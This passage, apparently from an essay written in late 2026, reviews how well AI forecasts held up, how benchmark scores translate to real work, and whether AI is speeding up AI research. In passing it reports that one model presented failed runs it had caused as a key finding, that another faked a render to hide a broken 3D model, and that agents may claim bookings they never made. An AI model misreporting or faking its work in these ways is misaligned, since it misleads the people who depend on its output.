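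| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Wrong for most jobs, closer for programming |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed the deadline |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet | AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Right |
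| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are likely within a year | Right, but a few months late |
| Gary Marcus, for 2025 | There will be no AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | It is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |

Several of these verdicts depend on who scores the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth counts against his advice, since a student who followed it would have missed a career with a shortage of workers. But it doesn't test his claim that AI would be better at reading scans. A hospital might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans more accurately, because radiologists also do other work.

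Altman's prediction also failed less badly for coding than for other work. Coding agents were a success, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year. But Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, argues that no other kind of work got an equivalent, and describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, calls Amodei's 90% claim false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines isn't a useful way to measure how much of the programming AI does.

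Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will take between six and 18. That rule would have worked well for many claims about models, but not for Musk's 2025 claim that superintelligence would arrive that year or the next "for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, he seems to have been wrong again.

Lists like the one in the table exaggerate how often optimists are wrong, because people rarely collect dull predictions. Taylor's list mostly contains overestimates, and she warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. A fairer sample comes from people who commit to a set of predictions and later grade every one. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has done this with 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Most of the misses were right about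 the direction but wrong about the timing. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year, and this happened after the deadline.

Skeptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he includes among the correct ones his prediction that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor agrees that Marcus got this right, and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

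But many of Marcus's predictions were that something dramatic wouldn't happen within a year, which is usually true. If each of the 17 had been 90% likely to come true, anyone making them would have expected to get about 15 right. Others, such as that language models would still be unreliable, were so vague that they could hardly be wrong. The 2022 tournament had the same problem, since a rule that predicted no change beat most individuals. A skeptic earns credit only for being right when informed people expected otherwise, as Marcus was when he disagreed with Musk's and Altman's forecasts for 2025.

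Marcus's predictions for 2024 held for nearly all of that year but missed the important development. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025), he says that all seven of his main predictions were right, including that the field would still have only GPT-4-level models, "with a possible asterisk" for o3. Reasoning models like o3 then drove much of the rapid progress of the next two years, while someone who relied on his list would have expected a plateau in 2025.

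Skeptics who aren't critics of AI have also underestimated how fast it would progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows Metaculus results from May in which AI was still well behind the site's professionals, so the tie may not hold on every kind of question. Even so, Cowen's estimate looks much more accurate than Silver's.

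### Revenue, jobs and growth

If people simply underestimate AI, their forecasts of its economic effects should also be too low. Revenue forecasts fit this pattern. The AI Digest participants expected $16 billion for 2025, about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion when revenue was already about $6.4 billion. But many also expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting point would still have given only $19.2 billion.

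Forecasters underestimated AI revenue again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by December may have been too high. Most LEAP panelists also underestimated the growth of AI use at work. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

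Forecasts of AI's other effects were right or too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. That forecast was easy to get right and doesn't help us choose between the two views, because many people who expect AGI by 2030 also expected the economy to look normal in 2026. The lack of change does count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by then, such as the person on Taylor's list who expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs in 2025 after six more months of improvement. The number of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was also only a third of what the AI Digest participants expected.

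An earlier tournament on Metaculus had mixed results too. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 questions and found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, though possibly by chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures tracked AI. The questions about computing power, for example, partly concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions came due before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 began to change the industry.

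No single correction fits every forecast. Moving all predictions about AI earlier would have improved those for mathematics and revenue but worsened those for public concern and SWE-bench Verified. The errors also changed over time. Prieto's forecasters slightly overestimated economic measures before 2023, while later groups greatly underestimated revenue.

### Narrow ranges

Most people are also too sure of their forecasts, whichever way they lean. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For example, he asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer to that question fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at most half of them could turn out to be right (Carlini, 2025).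 If people were well calibrated, about 90% would be.

Carlini could see that forecasters were overconfident before any of the questions had been settled. They could have guaranteed being right by giving a range from 0% to 100%, but they chose ranges that sounded precise. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others predicted that the best AI would rank in the bottom half of programmers, when he thought an existing model was probably already in the top half. He saw the same overconfidence in people who expect AGI soon and in those who think language models will never be useful.

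A forecaster can therefore have a good median and still score badly. Steinhardt, who had practiced calibration, gave nearly the same median for MATH in 2024 as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 80.7% against 80%. But he gave more probability to very high scores. When he checked in 2023, Metaculus users thought the result was about twice as likely to exceed the top of the experts' range as the top of his.

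### Do accurate forecasters agree about AGI?

The people with the best records on recent questions disagree about when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily have been chance. The AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That is a strong result for a group that expects AGI soon, though staff who did badly had less reason to share their names.

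The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link in its 2022 tournament by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero. The tournament had so few questions about AI that it could have missed a weak connection, but its results give no reason to trust one side's long-term views because of that side's short-term scores.

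One explanation is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly over how closely benchmark scores track progress toward AGI, a disagreement that a survey of next year's scores can't settle.

When AI masters a benchmark earlier than expected, some people should move their AGI dates more than others. Suppose two people in 2025 both expected AI to master FrontierMath in 2029 and to reach AGI in 2040. The first thought AGI would come about 11 years after AI became excellent at mathematics. AI mastered FrontierMath three years early, so this person should now expect AGI around 2037. The second thought AGI depended on AI learning on the job, and saw mathematics as a separate skill. This person was just as wrong about FrontierMath but has little reason to change their AGI date. Most people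 are somewhere in between and should move their dates by less than three years.

The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%, although only five domain experts answered, according to Hadshar. If he does, both groups will score badly, but the superforecasters will do clearly worse, with a Brier score of 0.98 against the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will win by less than a hundredth of a point, with 0.0001 against 0.0081.

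## Does success on tests carry over to ordinary work?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which tests AI on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. The same model scores only 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* by the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026). Supporters of the scaling and incremental views mostly accept both kinds of result, but disagree about which is the better guide to AGI and how long the gap between the scores will last.

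### Why a score can overstate usefulness

Benchmark designers like tasks that a computer can grade, because paying experts to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models get the most practice at the work that is easiest to test. A computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests, but nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a marketing plan suits the client. Patel estimates that IT is about 1% of the economy and that well-specified coding is a small fraction of IT.

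Models may also have practiced on problems very similar to those in the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to a school that teaches to the SAT. Its students' scores can rise more than their knowledge.

A test question usually comes with everything needed to answer it. At work, someone has to find out which spreadsheet is current, why the client disliked the last version and who must approve the next one. Employees pick up most of this without anyone writing it down.

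Even a model with the right skills and context will make occasional mistakes, and in a long job they add up. Take a job of 20 steps, all of which have to be right. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting the whole job right is

0.98²⁰ = 67%

To reach 90%, it would need to be 99.5% accurate on each step, which means making about a quarter as many mistakes.

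The example somewhat understates how many jobs the model would get right. Real mistakes often cluster, because one misunderstood instruction can ruin several steps of the same job, so the same number of mistakes spoils fewer jobs. Models can also fix some of their own errors. If the model in the example fixed half of them, it would get 82% of jobs right, and if it fixed nine in ten, it would get 96% right.

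Failures take up a lot of time mainly because nobody knows which jobs have failed without checking. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and checking the AI's version takes two. The person checks every job and redoes the failures from scratch. At a 67% success rate, that takes an average of 2 + 0.33 × 10 = 5.3 hours per job. At 20% the average is ten hours, so the AI saves no time, and below 20% it adds time. A model can therefore improve a great deal before it is worth using, and then become so quite quickly.

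### Tests of consistency and finished work

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions. Given several tries, the same five models got at least one right answer in every group, so they had the ability but didn't use it every time.

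The 86% probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these errors matter more for operating a website than for drafting a contract.

The coding company Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an AI's change to real open-source software is good enough for the project to accept. A change that works can still fail, for instance because other programmers would find it hard to maintain. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Letting the model think for longer didn't always help. At its maximum effort setting,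 Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down. One model's top setting is weak evidence about test-time compute in general, but it suggests that companies can't always make a model more reliable by paying for more thinking time.

Hong and colleagues gave models the kind of work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded it as they would an employee's. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have revised or rejected everything they produced if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean they could take over 65% of the work. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November,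 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale and the Center for AI Safety, covers the widest range of work, including architecture, 3D design, video, audio and data analysis. Scale reports that the typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. Human judges compare the AI's finished work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. The scores below up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two come from Anthropic's November comparison, which Hinchcliffe reports. The right-hand column applies the scores to the ten-hour job above, with two hours for checking.

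| Model | Acceptable projects | Average human hours per ten-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Best model when the index came out | 2.5% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 11.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 7.9 |

On these assumptions, using the best AI wasted a little time in mid-2026 but saved about a fifth of the time by November. The true break-even point depends on how long checking takes and how much of a failed attempt a person can reuse, so it will vary a lot between kinds of work.

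Part of the earlier rise came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety had added a second AI agent that inspects each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, not far below what the typical project pays. This setup is a fair test of what AI can do now, but the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

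The Center for AI Safety also tested an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, which requires the same computer skills that the AI workers lack. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would reward convincing fakes.

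On these projects, AI was no less likely to succeed on those that had taken the professional longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they can finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. This weakens the scaling view's argument that AI's time horizon on ordinary work is its horizon on METR's software tasks with a fixed discount. An AI with a horizon of one working year on software might still fail at some jobs that take a person an afternoon. Even if the discount argument is wrong about how AI improves at ordinary work, it could still be right that the improvement is fast.

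### Signs that the gap is closing

The best evidence that success on tests carries over to ordinary work is the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to 41.3% in about five months. The index uses projects that clients had commissioned for their own purposes, and these are much more varied than the tasks in a programming test.

METR has also begun testing models on work that has no checkable answer, with less impressive results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent without being one METR wants to use.

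Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters may therefore never have as clear a trend for judgment as they have for software.

Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making, a small part of its work. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. They expect AI to have much more economic impact as it reaches human quality on more tasks.

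AI companies' sales suggest that customers are finding uses for their products. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in combined annualized revenue, more than three times the combined figure for those two and xAI at the end of 2025. Some of that money is spent on experiments that will fail, but customers probably wouldn't raise their spending so fast if they got nothing useful. That revenue is still only about 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays each year for work people could do remotely. But revenue understates how much work AI does, because AI often costs far less than a person for the same task.

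AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd thinks his forecast of 12% by 2027 could still be on track. Reaching 12% would be fast growth for a workplace technology. But assistance can mean anything from writing a whole report to correcting an email, so the figure doesn't measure automation.

### Employment, adoption and profits

AI has so far had little visible effect on total US employment. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, HRD America, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, 2026). It also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. Few of the marketers and graphic designers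 who lost work to AI have probably taken those construction jobs.

Layoff counts can overstate AI's effect, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or understate it, because a hiring freeze isn't counted as a layoff. In a June 2026 survey of businesses, S&P Global asked about headcount instead. The share of respondents who said AI had reduced their workforce over the past year was five percentage points larger than the share who said AI had increased it. The previous survey had found a neutral or slightly positive effect. Larger firms increasingly expected losses, while small and medium-sized ones still expected gains. These figures count firms, so they don't measure how many jobs were involved.

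Employment can also change within occupations while the national average stays the same. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment trends across occupations were correlated with how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they used it to assist their own work. But seven of its 12 broader indicators showed no evidence of an AI-driven transformation as of May.

Freelance work should be among the first to show an effect, since clients can stop hiring without firing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result. Growth in AI projects could also occur alongside a decline in the work that AI can now do by itself.

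Many people have tried AI at work, but far fewer depend on it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Fortune, and the share is more than 60% in computing and publishing. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily.

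Profits have changed even less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. AI companies' revenue was growing very quickly, so much of that growth probably came from existing customers spending more. This fits the incremental view's account of slow reorganization quite well. But McKinsey published the survey in August, before Fable 5.2 was released, and a yes-or-no question would miss companies whose gains from AI had grown from small to large.

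### What both sides expected by now

AI's limited effect on the economy so far doesn't help us choose between the views, since Todd expected it as much as Narayanan and Kapoor did. In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two groups published jointly in Asterisk that November, says that both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Before then, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will mostly be able to move to other tasks, and that industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust it.

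Both groups thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't get distracted by the website, fail to book a flight and then claim to have booked one.

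Both groups predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In September 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics. One could argue that this work wasn't independent because people chose the problems, but both groups still seem to have underestimated AI's progress in research. Their prediction about everyday reliability has held up better so far.

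Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores reveal less about usefulness than the *AI 2027* group thinks they do. In their view, a model could fix software problems better than any person in a test and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* group accepts that there is an important gap between test scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. It expects AI's everyday failures to go away, plausibly within five years and probably within ten.

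The joint article doesn't name a near-term result that would settle the matter, and its authors were still trying to identify one. But their positions do imply some tests. If by 2029 AI can book travel, file taxes and shop online as dependably as a competent person, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about how long such problems last. If it can't, neither side will have been wrong, because both allowed for that outcome.

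A much higher score on the Remote Labor Index, such as 90%, could provide an earlier test. The *AI 2027* group would presumably expect clients to start giving AI most projects like those in the index. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the score to exaggerate how easily AI could replace freelancers, who might keep much of their business by handling unclear instructions, revisions and unusual requests. Clients' choices over the following year or two would then be better evidence than the score.

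## Will AI speed up AI research enough to bring AGI soon?

People with the shortest timelines expect AI to become very good at AI research and then help researchers fix its remaining weaknesses, though they don't think today's AI is good at most jobs. If they are right, the gap between AI's test scores and its performance at ordinary work could close within a year or two. Otherwise, the speed of progress will depend mostly on human researchers and the supply of chips, and dates in the 2030s or 2040s look more reasonable.

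### From writing code to choosing experiments

AI research is a cycle in which researchers come up with an idea for a better training method, write code to test it, run the experiment on many chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. AI took over much of the coding first, partly because a computer can check whether code works. The next task to automate is choosing the experiments, which takes research taste. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Better experiments lead to a better model, which can do more of the next round of research.

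How much this helps depends on the steps that stay slow. Suppose coding takes up 60% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then becomes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 2.2

times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before. This rule is known as Amdahl's law. It also means that the last few tasks matter most. If AI does its share instantly, automating half of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

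Researchers can do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, for instance by coding and running ten small trials instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. After Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code, METR (2026) estimated the effect on research productivity in a July note. It used a standard formula from economics that raises the increase in coding to the power of coding's share of the job. If coding had been half the job, researchers were 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the same case.

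Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, assumed that each new line of code was worth as much as an old one. If half of the new code is padding, his formula gives 2 instead of 2.83. Kwa also said that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

Surveying researchers leaves the question open. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Participants put the value multiplier at 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR had some doubts about the size of these numbers. That same month, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized a survey of AI use for its sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

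### A model with 33 parameters and one with 8

The AI Futures Model simulates the whole feedback loop between AI progress and AI research. It totals the coding work done by human programmers and AI agents, then uses that total, along with research taste and computing power for experiments, to calculate how quickly AI improves. The improved AI then does more of the work in the next step. The model has 33 parameters, and its forecasters run it many times with different values to get a range of dates.

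One of those parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon grows steadily but never becomes infinite. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. These two patterns are hard to tell apart in a few years of noisy data. Changing this assumption alone could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

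This was one reason the AI Futures Project also started using AI's speed-up of programmers. The simplest version of this method subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate. In August Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. His median was about six months earlier, partly because the doubling time in the full model shortens as AI takes over more coding.

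The forecast depends more on how quickly the speed-up doubles than on its current size. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be about a year later. Anthropic's staff surveys showed the speed-up rising from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which means the added speed doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo discounted that rate because the final survey was about an unusually strong model and because he partly deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. At ten months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030.

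Kwa's own model, published in February, has only 8 parameters and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equation is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the amount of human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so dividing L by 1 − f gives Amdahl's law again. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and computing power matter, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. As software and computing power improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve, which speeds up research and so makes f rise faster.

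The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates every task and that time horizons don't grow at an accelerating rate. Only two parameters could delay the result much: β, and how much better AI has to get to automate more tasks. Both have to be near the pessimistic end of his ranges to push the date past 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

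That conclusion is too strong, because his parameter values were, as he put it, "basically educated guesses". AI did so little research before 2026 that data from then couldn't show whether the loop works as he assumed. The AI Futures Model has the same problem. Still, the 2032 date doesn't depend on time horizons, so distrusting METR's measurements isn't a reason to dismiss it.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

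The AI Futures Project has published dates for several milestones, which makes its revisions hard to follow. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. In April 2026 the project moved its AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. The table covers two milestones that should come before AGI. The August and November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

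| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

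In April both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time for METR's horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he requires of an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At his doubling time, that change brings the date about six months closer. Someone less impressed by the model could reasonably leave out that part of the revision.

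The November revision was larger. In less than three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved at least a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues said the biggest reason was a new METR report.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews with its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses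 gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no bottleneck holding progress back. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

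Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR warned that outsiders therefore have to take more of its conclusions on trust than it would like, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, so outsiders have to trust METR's finding that there are none.

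Anthropic made the acceleration of AI research sound smaller in public than in its private numbers, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a reason to look fast. In August, it publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

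The larger doubt is whether AI agents caused the speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in November 2026, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's scores had also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to be the reason. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

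When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times, which also fits the explanation that Anthropic had been catching up. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% is a guess about why progress is still fast now, and the evidence behind it is mostly redacted. Earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought other explanations were more likely than a research feedback loop, and noted that Mythos was probably about five times larger than earlier models. METR's finding on training compute makes larger models a weaker explanation now, but it doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

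### Why doubling the pace takes so much

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers mostly improve training methods, which are only one source of progress. At the rates given earlier, more chips multiply effective computing power by 2.5 each year and better methods multiply it by 3.5, for a combined factor of 8.75. Doubling that pace would fit two years' growth into one, a factor of about 77. If chips still contribute a factor of 2.5, better methods have to contribute a factor of about 31, which would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast, since AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

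Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its report, calls this estimate very uncertain. The estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but METR has good reasons to distrust such reports.

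A tenfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the rest of METR's findings. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work, or speed up all of it. Yet people were still doing the most important parts of training. AI may help with those parts too, by preparing data and analyzing results, so that a person can make ten decisions in the time one used to take. Or AI may be speeding up the work less than METR thinks.

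Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's estimate with little adjustment. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although other measures had been running behind that schedule. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
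| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but they aren't independent, because nearly all of the methods use data from the same company. The last method is the least convincing. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, so the runs that survive the filter are very unusual. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and reached no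 firm conclusion. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made mistakes. Adding a second condition, that AI's speed-up was only 1.2 times in May, led to predictions of slower progress.

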